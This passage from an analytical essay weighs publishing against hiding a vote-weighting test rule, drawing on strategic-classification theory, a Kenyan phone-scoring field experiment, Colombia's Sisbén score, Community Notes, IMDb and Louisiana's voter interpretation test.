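The second assumption matters because choosing a rule at random can help the operators, provided they reveal the result at the right time. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares two ways of using a random rule. In both, the operators announce the odds, and an imagined adversary then chooses the next person to cause as many mistakes as possible. In the first, the person responds knowing only the odds, and the operators draw the rule afterwards.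 In the second, the operators draw the rule and show it to the person, who then responds.

Ahmadi and colleagues count how many more mistakes the operators make than if they had used the best single rule throughout. If the operators hide the draw, these extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of people, so the average per person may never fall. If they reveal it, and the adversary has fixed the order of people in advance, the extra mistakes grow only like *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *T* is the number of people. With a thousand times as many people, the operators then make about a hundred times as many extra mistakes, so the average per person falls to about a tenth.

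The operators gain from revealing the draw because they share some interests with the people they judge. A qualified person wants the right decision as much as the operators do, and the operators can predict how people will act when those people know the rule. Ahmadi and colleagues' method uses this predictability by announcing, at random moments, a rule that accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to fake, so the operators see people's true features and can work out how every candidate rule would have treated each person.

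A weighting authority could copy the idea by announcing that everyone will count equally in the next vote and holding the test anyway. Ben would have no reason to cram, unless he thought the result might affect his weight later. The authority could then compare how people answer when nothing is at stake with how they answer when their influence depends on the test. A large gap would suggest gaming, although people may also try less hard when a test doesn't count. The comparison wouldn't work if the authority kept the equal-weight rounds secret, because people would still have a reason to cram.

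Whether an authority should reveal a draw early depends on whether it wants people to prepare. The testers who tossed a coin between two tests had to hide the result until Ben had prepared, because they wanted him to prepare for both. Ahmadi and colleagues, however, treat every change people make as faking, so the operators lose nothing by removing people's reason to change.

### When publication leads to better preparation

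Publishing a rule can also change how people prepare. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) model a firm that uses an algorithm to hire workers. The algorithm uses causal features, which make a worker more productive, and correlational features, which merely tend to accompany productivity. Wang and colleagues find that the firm gains from publishing the algorithm under a broad set of conditions, even if applicants respond by faking the correlational features. If everyone can fake a correlational feature, the firm can no longer use it to distinguish between applicants, and those who want to stand out have to invest in causal features. In some cases the algorithm even predicts better after publication. Applicants are often worse off because they have to make the extra investment.

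Suppose a test of responsiveness rewards people for saying "that's a fair point" because good reasoners often say it. The phrase correlates with good reasoning but doesn't cause it, so if the authority published the rule, people would soon say it whether or not they reasoned well. Practice in checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises is closer to a causal feature, since it should make people reason better. Publishing a rule that rewards this skill would help if the authority could score it and people could learn it. If the authority can observe only features like the stock phrase, publication will make the test useless.

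Applicants' losses matter more in weighting than in hiring. A firm may reasonably care most about its own results, but a weighting rule is supposed to serve the same people who would have the burden of preparing for its test. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, the research did not consider other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition.

### A public rule with less at stake

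An authority that fears gaming can also publish its rule but make weights depend less on scores. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why this can make decisions more accurate. In their model, people differ in their true quality and also in how good they are at gaming. In a simple version,

measured score = true quality + *β* × gaming ability

where *β* is the sensitivity of the rule, meaning how much a person's reward rises with each point of measured score. The more sensitive the rule, the more people game it. Gaming loses information only because people differ in how much they do it. If everyone added the same amount, the operators could simply subtract it.

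When quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and the operators set the rest of the rule as well as they can, the average squared error is

error = (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

The first term is the loss from taking too little account of real differences between people, and the second is the loss from rewarding skill at gaming.

| Sensitivity *β* | How the operators arrive at it | Average squared error |
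|---|---|---|
| 0 | ignore the scores | 1.00 |
| 1 | trust the scores as if nobody gamed | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | keep refitting the rule to the latest data until it settles | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | choose the best rule in advance, allowing for its effect on gaming | 0.29 |

With these values, trusting the scores completely is as bad as ignoring them. Refitting the rule solves most of the problem, and going slightly below the refitted value helps a little more. At 0.68 the operators already make the best use of the data they have, so reducing the sensitivity slightly makes their use of it only a little worse, but it makes the data more accurate.

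Once the lower sensitivity has reduced gaming, the scores become more trustworthy, and the operators have to resist raising the sensitivity to 0.74, which would make the best use of that data. If people expect the operators to raise it, they will go on gaming. Publishing the rule helps because everyone could see the operators break their commitment. A secret reduction in sensitivity would achieve little, since people who don't know that the stakes have fallen have no reason to game less.

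Frankel and Kartik's result can reverse if the operators value the skill that gaming takes. For example, skill at studying for a test might also help someone study a proposal before a vote. In the simple version above, the operators should make the rule more sensitive than the refitted one if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what they care about and true quality makes up the rest. The result can also reverse if they want people to work harder. For scores with several components, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the influence of the easily gamed ones most. A weighting authority might therefore give more weight to a live discussion with an opponent than to a list of arguments that people can memorise.

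A flatter rule reduces the gain from cheating, but it can also make results worse. Ana, Ben and Cem have honest scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and only Ana supports the proposal. Suppose the authority sets each person's weight halfway between their score and an equal share of one third. If Ben fakes a score of 0.6, his weight rises by 0.2 instead of 0.4.

But the mixture also reduces Ana's honest weight from 0.60 to 0.47 of the total, while Ben and Cem rise to 0.27 each. Ana now has less than half, so the proposal fails even if nobody cheats. Ben no longer needs to fake anything, because he already gets the result he wanted under the flatter rule. Ana now has the stronger motive to cheat, because raising her score from 0.6 to 0.74 would give her back just over half of the total weight and the proposal would pass.

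Frankel and Kartik measure success by average error, so they count a small mistake in someone's weight as a small loss. But in a vote, a small change in weights can reverse the decision. If scores made up 62.5% of the weighting and equal shares made up the rest, Ana would keep exactly half of the total weight, enough to pass the proposal. Ben would then gain 0.25 by faking, and any gain would let him block Ana. A flatter rule is therefore safer when many people vote and small errors tend to cancel out than in a group of three, where one person's faking can decide the vote.

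## What happened when real scoring rules were published or kept secret?

Models of gaming have to assume how much people fake and how well they guess a hidden rule, and there is little evidence on either. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe what seems to be the first field test of a scoring rule trained to withstand gaming. They randomly varied both the rule and whether people could see it.

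### Paying Kenyans to look rich

Many Kenyans borrow from "digital credit" apps, which decide how much to lend by analysing how an applicant uses their phone. Borrowers have good reason to work out which phone behaviour the apps reward. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitates these lenders and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid small weekly rewards instead. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

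In the early weeks, some participants received a flat payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. Others received a reward for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers varied these rewards at random to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

They assumed that changing a behaviour by *d* units costs a person ½*cd*², where *c* is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Someone who earns *β* cents per unit then gains most by choosing

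*d* = *β*/*c*

So if *c* is 0.48 for phone calls, a reward of one cent per call should produce about two extra calls a week. The right-hand column below shows the results of the same calculation for other behaviours.

| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Extra units per week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
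| Average call length, in seconds | about 3.1 million | almost none |

These estimates are rough. A more direct estimate for texts sent was 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16. But the differences between behaviours are very large, and most of them make sense. For example, sending more texts is easier than getting more people to text you, which requires their cooperation.

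People also differed in how easily they could game the app. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than the rest. Observable traits like this didn't explain most of the variation, and people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as people at the 10th. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this kind of difference makes scores less informative about the people being scored.

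### Two rules, each hidden or published

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as high earners. Other versions rewarded people classified as intelligent, married, technically skilled or sociable. For each target, the researchers trained a standard rule, on the assumption that people would keep using their phones as before, and a robust rule, which accounted for the gaming it would cause.

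For income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The robust rule cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.107 cents, ignored texts received, and penalised evening texts, which are a little harder to manipulate. By the formula above, the standard rule gives an average person a reason to send 11 fewer texts a week, while the robust rule's penalty on all texts sent gives them a reason to send only about three fewer.

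The researchers then randomised whether people saw the formula. Some people learned only the target and the maximum reward. Others also saw the formula in plain language and could move sliders to see what they would earn. Nobody who had seen the formula for a target later faced the same target with the formula hidden.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each person's payment under a rule with the payment they should have received given their actual income, test result or other characteristic. The figures below are root mean squared errors across all the targets, a measure that gives large errors more weight than small ones.

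| | Formula hidden | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rules raised their error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule raised its error by 11% compared with keeping it hidden. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% loss from transparency for robust rules, but they compare a published robust rule with a hidden *standard* rule. This is the loss an organisation would face if it switched from a secret standard rule to a published robust one.

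Once the formulas were public, the robust rules clearly outperformed the standard ones across all targets combined, but for income alone the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why secrecy helped in Kenya

Hiding a robust rule made it less accurate in Ghalme and colleagues' work, but hiding the robust rules in Kenya made them more accurate, so the price of opacity there was negative (about −$0.42).

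One likely reason is that people who didn't know the formula guessed badly without doing much harm. Across all the targets, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour under hidden rules went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% under published rules. In the income challenge, people who saw the formula sent an average of 17.5 fewer texts and made 13.7 more calls. People who knew only the target sent 12.5 more texts and made 4.7 fewer calls, perhaps because they imagined that rich people text a lot. None of these four averages is statistically significant, but they fit the wider pattern. When the formula was hidden, assuming that people behaved as they did without rewards was the best way to predict which rules would be accurate.

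The shape of the rule probably mattered too. Under a cutoff, a qualified person who guesses the rule wrongly can lose the whole benefit. The Kenyan payments rose gradually with the score, and the robust rules mostly gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to change, so someone who guessed wrongly lost a few shillings. A rule that makes a person's weight proportional to their score would resemble the Kenyan rules in this respect, while one that gives full weight only above a cutoff would be closer to Ghalme and colleagues' examples.

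### How far to trust the 23%

The estimated losses from transparency have changed over time. The July 2023 revision of an earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), put them at 17% for standard rules and 6% for robust ones. The latest figures, in the August 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), include the same four errors as the table above, so the estimates of 23% and 9.3% are still current.

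But a result in the appendix makes the cost of transparency look much less certain. When the researchers left out participants who had already earned rewards for changing the behaviours that a rule later counted, both rules did better in public. The standard rule's error fell from $5.12 when hidden to $4.68 when published, and the robust rule's fell from $4.41 to $4.11. The hidden figures for the remaining participants are imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45 for the standard rule, so this is poor evidence that publication helps. It is still a reason not to treat 23% as a constant of human behaviour. The robust rule still beat the standard rule in public in this smaller sample, and that finding seems more dependable.

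The researchers also preferred targets for which the two methods produced noticeably different rules. They acknowledge that this tends to select targets that are sensitive to manipulation. Publishing the standard rule would probably have caused a smaller loss for a randomly chosen target.

However, the experiment may overstate how well secrecy works, because it gave people little time to learn. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and the final stage ran for only a couple of months. The fraudster with the 30 SIM cards had more time and much more to gain. A hidden weighting rule would be in use for years, and parties and campaign groups could pay people to work it out.

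A more basic problem with drawing lessons for weights is that phone use, even before any gaming, explained less than 3% of the variation in people's income or in their performance on a reasoning test. If a rule explains 3% of the variation, paying everyone the same average amount instead increases the error by only about 1.5%. A small amount of gaming could erase the rule's advantage. Equal pay corresponds to one person, one vote, so an authority needs to know whether its rule still beats equal weights after gaming, not just whether a robust rule beats a standard one.

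### Estimating the damage before publication

An authority can't undo publishing its rule, so it might reasonably want to know beforehand how much it would lose. The Kenyan experiment suggests that this may be predictable. Using only the costs estimated in the first stage, Björkegren and colleagues' model predicted that robust rules would lose 9.8% from transparency, close to the 9.3% they later observed.

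The model was much worse at predicting the error of standard rules after publication. It predicted $7.78, but the actual figure was $4.64. The researchers suggest that their method works by avoiding rules that are prone to manipulation, even when it gets the amount of manipulation wrong. If so, an authority could improve its rule with fairly rough estimates of what is easy to fake.

Asking people might even be enough to get started. The researchers surveyed 13 experts and 158 online workers about how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The survey's cost estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental ones. Yet in simulations, rules based on the survey substantially outperformed the standard rule for income and roughly matched it for intelligence. One online worker pointed out that if the reward for talking exceeded the price of a call, they would phone a friend and leave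 the line open all day. A designer would do well to collect such suggestions before settling on a test.

Two simpler remedies did less well in simulations. Dropping the behaviours that are easiest to fake also removed useful information, sometimes leaving nothing predictive enough to use. Retraining a standard rule whenever people adapted to it, a common industry practice, nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds. Its performance then deteriorated, and for intelligence it eventually did worse than if the rule had never been retrained.

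### Colombia's poverty score

While people in Kenya tried to look rich for a few dollars, families in Colombia could get subsidised health insurance by looking poor. Beginning in 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a national system called Sisbén, which scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). The score combined answers about housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families qualified for the insurance with a score of 47 or less.

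Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records from 1994 to 2003 of about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of Colombia's population. At first, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify them. Many local politicians exploited this by holding more interviews around elections, which was strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials learned the algorithm that turned answers into scores. The distribution of scores then developed a sharp break at the eligibility limit of 47, with too many families just inside the limit and too few just outside.

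The records contain other traces of cheating. Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities where an unusually high proportion of families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. In most records, the score matched the answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the computer calculate the score. But a few municipalities recorded many scores of zero, which no set of answers could produce.

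Camacho and Conover consider several innocent explanations for the break at 47:

- **A change in the economy.** If more families had really become poor enough to qualify, other surveys should show it. But in national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where nobody had a reason to cheat, the same formula produced a smooth distribution.
- **Better targeting.** Officials might have learned to interview the people who needed help most. However, the balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed about the same.
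- **A different mix of municipalities.** Poorer places might have carried out more of the later interviews. The municipalities' average poverty did not change in a way that could explain the break.

None of these would naturally produce a jump at exactly 47, so the case for manipulation is very strong. The case that the algorithm's release *caused* it is somewhat weaker, because there was no comparison group of municipalities that remained unaware of the algorithm, and people were also learning during the same years that eligibility depended on a score of 47. An official who knew only the cutoff could have made families look poorer by trial and error. But knowing the algorithm would have let an official change just enough answers to get a family under the cutoff, which fits the sharp break in the scores.

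Local officials, rather than the general public, learned the algorithm, and their municipalities conducted the interviews and processed the results. There are anecdotes about families hiding their possessions, and even borrowing children, but Camacho and Conover focus on politicians, who could win votes by getting people onto the programme. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. It seems to have been smaller where there were more community organisations and more people read newspapers, both of which make cheating riskier for officials.

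In Colombia, the people best placed to abuse the rule understood it well, while most of the people it scored did not. Publishing the algorithm might have led more families to lie in their interviews, but it would also have helped a newspaper or a community group ask why so many of the mayor's neighbours scored exactly 47. A weighting authority risks the same abuse if local testers know the formula, record people's answers and care who wins the vote. Such a tester could raise or lower Ben's score even if the authority hid the formula from him.

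### Why Colombia now keeps the algorithm secret

Colombia has replaced the scoring method several times. The current version sorts households into four broad groups, from extreme poverty to not poor. The National Planning Department, which runs it, keeps the algorithm confidential. The department mainly argues that people would adjust their answers if they knew how each one counted, which is a reasonable worry given what happened after 1997.

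Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, has criticised the secrecy. It worries that families can lose benefits because of a classification they have no way to understand, and that the government treats poor people as potential cheats while its own methods are not scrutinised. A family can correct a wrong answer about the number of rooms in its home but can't argue that the algorithm gives rooms too much importance.

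Both sides have a point, though their arguments partly concern different information. The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the exact value of each answer, because knowing it tells a family what to lie about. Families need to know which factors are used, and the evidence that those factors identify poor people, in order to object to the method, so Karisma's case for disclosure is strongest there. The bunching at 47 does little to justify hiding the algorithm from families, since officials appear to have done much of the cheating.

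In a related case in 2025, judgment T-067, Colombia's Constitutional Court sided with a citizen who had asked for the source code of CoronApp, the government's pandemic app. The court linked transparency about algorithms to the right of access to public information. Colombian law already required a public body that withholds information to show that disclosure would cause a specific and probable harm that outweighs the public interest. But CoronApp did not decide who received benefits, so users had little reason to game it, and the judgment leaves open how much evidence of likely gaming would justify keeping a scoring formula secret.

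### Community Notes and IMDb

A responsiveness rule would determine how much people's judgments count, unlike rules that score phone use or poverty. Two large websites already give some users' judgments more influence than others', and they have made opposite choices about whether to keep their rules secret.

X publishes the code that decides which Community Notes appear under posts, along with the notes and ratings it works from. Roughly speaking, the algorithm explains each rating as

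rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

It estimates all of these from the pattern of ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their support and the note's helpfulness stays low. To score well, a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. A rating's effect therefore depends on who else gave a similar one, and a thousand like-minded people may have less influence than a smaller, more varied group.

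Anyone who reads the code can see how a group might attack this. Its members could rate unimportant notes as their opponents would, so that the algorithm classifies them as opponents and counts their ratings of an important note as coming from the other side. Hiding the code would make the attack harder to calibrate, but people could still work out the general idea from the publicly stated aim of rewarding agreement across divides.

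Researchers have used the published algorithm to test for weaknesses. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes that it targeted. Real raters may behave differently from simulated ones, and recruiting 5% of all raters would be a large operation, though a much smaller group might make up 5% of those who rate a particular note. The result is still worrying, and X can act on it. If X had kept the code secret, outsiders would have had much more trouble discovering the problem, though a determined group might have found it anyway by experimenting.

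IMDb, the film database, instead keeps its exact weighting method secret. It says that it accepts every user's vote but does not give every vote the same weight, and that it withholds the details to keep the method effective. When it detects unusual voting, it may switch to a different calculation. It did this in 2023 for *The Little Mermaid*, which had attracted a wave of very low ratings, and posted a notice on the film's page.

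IMDb is partly transparent. It shows how many people gave a film each score from 1 to 10, so anyone can calculate the ordinary average and see how far the weighted rating differs from it. But they can't tell whose votes IMDb discounted, or whether it treated sincere critics of the film as part of a campaign. This matters little for a film rating, but in a vote on a law, sincere critics would be entitled to know whether their votes had been discounted.

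We can't tell from this comparison whether Community Notes or IMDb is harder to game. Outsiders have the data to look for manipulation in Community Notes, so its failures are easy to find. IMDb's failures are mostly invisible, so we should expect a lack of published evidence against its method whether it works well or badly. The two sites also attract different attackers. A political movement may care a great deal about a correction to a viral post, while most people trying to push a film's rating up or down have less at stake and are less organised.

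### Would reasoning be harder to fake?

A test of responsiveness to reasons could be easier to fake than phone use. Saying "you've persuaded me" is even easier than sending a text. The Kenyan participants also had trouble guessing how a rich person uses a phone, whereas most people have some idea that open-minded people concede points, mention the other side's best argument, and avoid sounding certain. Publishing the aim alone might teach people these habits. If so, hiding the formula would protect a reasoning test less than it protected the phone rules.

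Other parts of the test could be very hard to fake, because spotting the flaw in an argument you have never seen requires the ability to spot flaws. Faking them may be more like changing your average call length, which hardly anyone in Kenya managed to do. But a person can have this ability and never use it on their own opinions. Ben might find every flaw in the test and still ignore a good argument against his favourite policy, so the part that is hardest to fake may not be the one the authority most wants to measure.

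Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that manipulation improves a rule's accuracy if the people who find it easiest are the ones the rule is meant to identify. For instance, when the target is technical skill, being good at fooling an app is some evidence of having it. Similarly, people who are good at working out what examiners want may also be good at following arguments. But it seems just as likely that they are more willing to say whatever is convenient, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

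In Kenya, sending fewer texts did not make anyone richer, so every change in behaviour was gaming. In a reasoning test, some of the change could be real improvement, so counting all of it as gaming would overstate the harm from publishing the rule.

A weighting authority could run its own version of the Kenyan experiment. It could pay people for particular behaviours, such as conceding a point or changing an answer, to find out which take little effort to produce. Then it could show the scoring formula to a random half of a new group and compare how accurately the formula scored each half. The second step would be much harder than it was in Kenya, where the researchers could check the app's guesses against an intelligence test or people's reported income. No comparable record shows how responsive to reasons Ben really is. The authority would need an independent measure, such as how people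 treat new arguments when they don't think anyone is scoring them, and it would have to show that this measure was better than the test it was meant to check.

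## Who can abuse a rule that outsiders cannot see?

Hiding the rule makes cheating harder for Ben but easier for the people who write and run the rule. They choose the test arguments, class them as sound or unsound, decide what counts as being moved by one, and pick the test date. Any of these choices can change the result of a vote, and under a secret rule only the operators know how they made them.

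### Three swapped arguments

Suppose an operator dislikes the proposal that Ana supports, and knows from her past tests which arguments she gets wrong. On a typical test, eight of the ten sound arguments move her and so do two of the ten unsound ones, so she scores 8/10 − 2/10 = 0.6. The operator replaces two sound arguments that would move her with two sound ones that did not move her before, and one unsound argument she would reject with an unsound one that did. Her score falls to 6/10 − 3/10 = 0.3. If Ben and Cem do as well on the new arguments as on the old ones, the total weight is now 0.7, Ana holds 43% of it, and the proposal fails.

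All twenty arguments may be reasonable ones that the operator has classified correctly, and Ana could have scored 0.3 through bad luck. If each sound argument has an 80% chance of moving her and each unsound one a 20% chance, an honest test gives her 0.3 or less about 9% of the time. So one low score is weak evidence of tampering, even to someone who has read the whole test. Three in a row would be decent evidence, since that would happen by chance only about once in 1,500 times. But to notice the pattern, somebody has to collect the scores and know which side the operator was on. If individual scores are confidential, only Ana and the operators can see hers.

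Publishing the whole pool of arguments would stop cruder tricks, such as classing Ana's best arguments as unsound, but it wouldn't stop this one if the operator still picked the twenty. An operator could also do much more damage than Ben can by cramming, because Ben changes only his own weight, while an operator can change everybody's.

### Louisiana's interpretation test

Officials in the American South used tests like this to decide who could vote at all. From 1921, Louisiana's constitution required people registering to vote to "give a reasonable interpretation" of any clause in the state or federal constitution. Registrars, the local officials who kept the voting rolls, rarely used the test at first because the Democratic Party already barred Black voters from its primaries, the only elections that mattered. The courts ended white primaries in 1944, and Black registration rose from about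 1,000 that year to about 161,000 in 1956.

A state legislative committee then joined with the Citizens' Councils, a segregationist organisation, to persuade registrars to enforce the test. A former registrar said the committee's chairman wanted her to "pull those hard cards" on Black applicants.

In *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana described how voter registrars tested applicants on constitutional clauses. A registrar decided whether to test an applicant, chose the clause (the state constitution alone had 443 sections), and judged the answer. One registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" from a white applicant, while another rejected a Black applicant's accurate paraphrase of a clause on taxing railway rolling stock. In East Feliciana Parish (the equivalent of a county), eight Black schoolteachers failed and eight illiterate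 white people passed.

In the 21 parishes known to have used the test, the number of Black voters on the rolls fell from 25,361 to 10,351 by August 1962, while white registration barely changed. At the end of 1962, the rolls included 8.6% of Black adults and 66.1% of white adults. Part of the fall came from Citizens' Council members challenging Black voters who had already registered. In Ouachita Parish, they got all but 595 of 5,782 removed. Voters who were removed then had to pass the test to get back on the rolls.

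In *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the District Court's ban on the test, focusing on the power it gave registrars. Louisiana admitted that it gave them no definite and objective standards, and it offered rejected applicants no effective remedy. The Court called the arrangement a "trap" and held that subjecting citizens to such arbitrary power was itself unlawful, so ordering registrars to use the test fairly would not have been enough. It also approved an order for monthly registration reports from the 21 parishes.

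The problem went well beyond Louisiana. According to a 1966 Supreme Court opinion excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Constitution 101 Resources*, courts had found discriminatory administration in all 26 voting cases from Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi that had reached final judgment. The Justice Department presumably sued where its evidence was strong, so these rulings don't show that every registrar cheated. Louisiana's four largest parishes, with almost 40% of the state's voters, never used the interpretation test.

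### Secrecy, discretion and the test itself

Secrecy caused only part of this harm; it mainly made the abuse hard to prove. Everyone could read the requirement in the state constitution, but applicants couldn't know which clause they would get or which answer the registrar would accept. Most registrars gave the test orally and so left no record of the answers they accepted. Where registrars kept written answers, the District Court could compare those of white and Black applicants, and the bias was obvious. Elsewhere, poor records made it nearly impossible to establish which qualified people the registrars had turned away.

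Registrars' discretion probably did more damage than secrecy. Even if Louisiana had published a model answer for every clause, a registrar could still have asked one applicant to interpret a tax provision and the next to interpret freedom of speech, or excused the second applicant altogether.

Other voting rules from the period help to separate the causes:

| Voting rule | What officials could decide | What went wrong anyway |
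|---|---|---|
| Grandfather clause, 1898 | Very little | The published text favoured white men |
| Interpretation test, 1921 | Whom to test, on which clause, and whether the answer was good enough | Registrars failed Black applicants at will |
| Citizenship test, 1962 | Very little | Most white voters were already on the rolls and did not have to take it |
| Literacy test, run impartially | Very little | Unequal schools had prepared Black citizens less well |

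Louisiana's grandfather clause exempted men from new voting requirements if they, their fathers or their grandfathers could vote before 1867, when Black Louisianans could not. The clause was public and still unjust, so publicity does not guarantee fairness. But anyone could see what it did, and the Supreme Court struck down a similar Oklahoma clause in 1915. The federal government had to assemble a huge body of evidence about individual applicants to defeat the interpretation test.

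Louisiana's replacement, the citizenship test, removed most of the discretion. Applicants drew one of ten cards, each with six multiple-choice questions, and needed four correct answers. In the 21 parishes, the courts still suspended the new test for people who could have registered while the old one was in use. The suspension applied in each parish until it made all its voters register again, because using the new test before then would have preserved the results of the earlier discrimination. Neither court decided whether the new test was lawful in itself.

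Even a fairly run test can be unfair. In 1959 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld North Carolina's literacy test. According to an Oxford University Press summary, the appeal did not claim that officials ran the test in a racially discriminatory way. In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the Court concluded that "impartial" use of a literacy test would perpetuate the inequality of the county's segregated schools.

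A weighting authority could remove some of these dangers by publishing its answers, drawing questions by lot and fixing the marking scheme in advance. These steps would not help Cem if he scored 0.2 because his school never taught him to analyse an argument. Discretion would also be hard to eliminate, because "sound argument" leaves almost as much room for judgment as "reasonable interpretation". Operators who claim to measure how well people reason should also expect to remind others of William Shaw, the legislative committee's lawyer, who told registrars that their test measured "native intelligence", which he said most white people had and most Black people lacked.

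Louisiana's registrars worked for a government that wanted Black citizens off the rolls, so we can't infer from them how often well-meaning testers would cheat. But a weighting rule might last for decades, and its designers can't choose who will run it later. The interpretation test had little effect for over thirty years, until a group of politicians began using it.

### What patterns of error can reveal

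Outsiders may be able to detect misuse without seeing the rule. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) analyses the people who design and run decision systems as agents of the public. In a principal-agent problem, an agent acts on behalf of a principal but has separate interests and knows things the principal can't observe. Operators may neglect accuracy, or avoid only the mistakes for which they expect blame, and then use secrecy to hide what they have done. They can justify the secrecy by citing fear of gaming, which is a more respectable reason than wanting to hide carelessness.

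Cofone and Strandburg therefore want operators to publish an error profile, which gives the rates at which a rule wrongly favours and wrongly refuses people, both overall and for each social group. Ben could not use it to cram, but it can show differences between groups that an average hides. A rule with a 10% error rate might be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another, if the second group is about 22% of the population. Two groups can also have similar total error rates but opposite kinds of error. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to.

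If a rule makes few errors in any group, Cofone and Strandburg see little sign of misuse. If it makes many false positives and many false negatives, they suspect neglect, and they give little weight to worries about gaming because there is not much accuracy to protect. For rules in between, they look for imbalance. Some imbalance is justified, as when criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. But they argue that strong disparities between groups, or an excess of one kind of error, should create a rebuttable presumption of disclosure, which would require the operators to reveal more about the rule unless they could justify the pattern. Failure to produce an error profile would also count against the operators.

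They accept that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best available, although they found in earlier work (2019) that disclosure permits gaming only under limited conditions. They also argue that accurate rules are usually hard to game, but this seems doubtful for a test of reasoning. One exception they allow is presence at a gang's hideout, which identifies members very well until they learn that the police are watching. Saying "that's a fair point" might likewise identify good reasoners until people learn that it counts, and a reasoning test could use many such signs.

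Their claim about inaccurate rules also needs qualifying, because the Kenyan phone rules were very inaccurate and publishing them still made them worse. Even so, an authority with a rule that inaccurate would do better to drop it than to hide it.

To count its errors, a weighting authority would also need a record of how responsive people really are, which it lacks. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. They also point out that anyone can compare results across groups without knowing which individual decisions were right. An authority could publish average scores by region, religion and schooling, and by which side people took in each vote.

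Suppose supporters and opponents both have an average weight of 0.4 when the operators have no stake in a vote. When the operators do have a stake, people on their side average 0.5 and people on the other side average 0.3. The gap could be innocent, since people may reason worse about subjects that matter to them, but that explanation would have to account for why only one side got worse. If the gap persists, it seems enough to justify the presumption. Comparing averages would miss an operator who targeted only Ana, because averages need many people. It also couldn't show on its own whether a low average for people with little schooling came from a biased test or from their schooling.

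Louisiana's registration figures were public and would easily have triggered the presumption. In 1960 a state body boasted that Black registration had fallen by 2,377 in four years while white registration had risen by 96,620. Even so, the registrars carried on until the federal government took the state to court. Group figures do little good unless someone independent of the operators can demand an explanation and act if it is inadequate.

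### Who learns a hidden rule first?

The registrars' accepted answers leaked, but only to white applicants. Many of these applicants saw cards with sample answers, and one signed the sample card by mistake. In one parish, almost every applicant's wording changed when the registrar changed the accepted answer. The District Court found that Black applicants were not allowed to see these answers.

Leaks can favour some people even if the operators are honest. Testers may tell friends and relatives how the rule works, and programmers may take that knowledge to new jobs. A rich campaign can also pay hundreds of people to take a test and compare results, from which people with technical skills can work out the formula. In Colombia, local officials learned how the Sisbén poverty score worked while most families did not.

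A small leak can have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 voters would each score 0.4 honestly, but 100 of them get the answer key and score 1.0. Their share of the total weight rises from 10% to 22%. If all 100 support a proposal that has 450 supporters in total, it passes with 52% of the weight instead of failing with 45%. The authority may go on trusting the scores after a partial leak, whereas if everybody had the key, it could see from the scores that the test was useless.

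Defenders of secrecy can reply that public rules also favour people who can pay for coaching. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that dominant groups are often better equipped to exploit what an authority discloses. Suppose the authority publishes its pool of arguments, free practice raises most people's scores to 0.6, and coaching raises the richest 100 to 0.8. Those 100 then hold 13% of the weight, compared with 10% if the rule stayed secret and 22% if it leaked to them alone. On these invented numbers, secrecy gives them less influence on average than publication only if the chance of such a leak is below about 25%, which would be hard to maintain over many votes.

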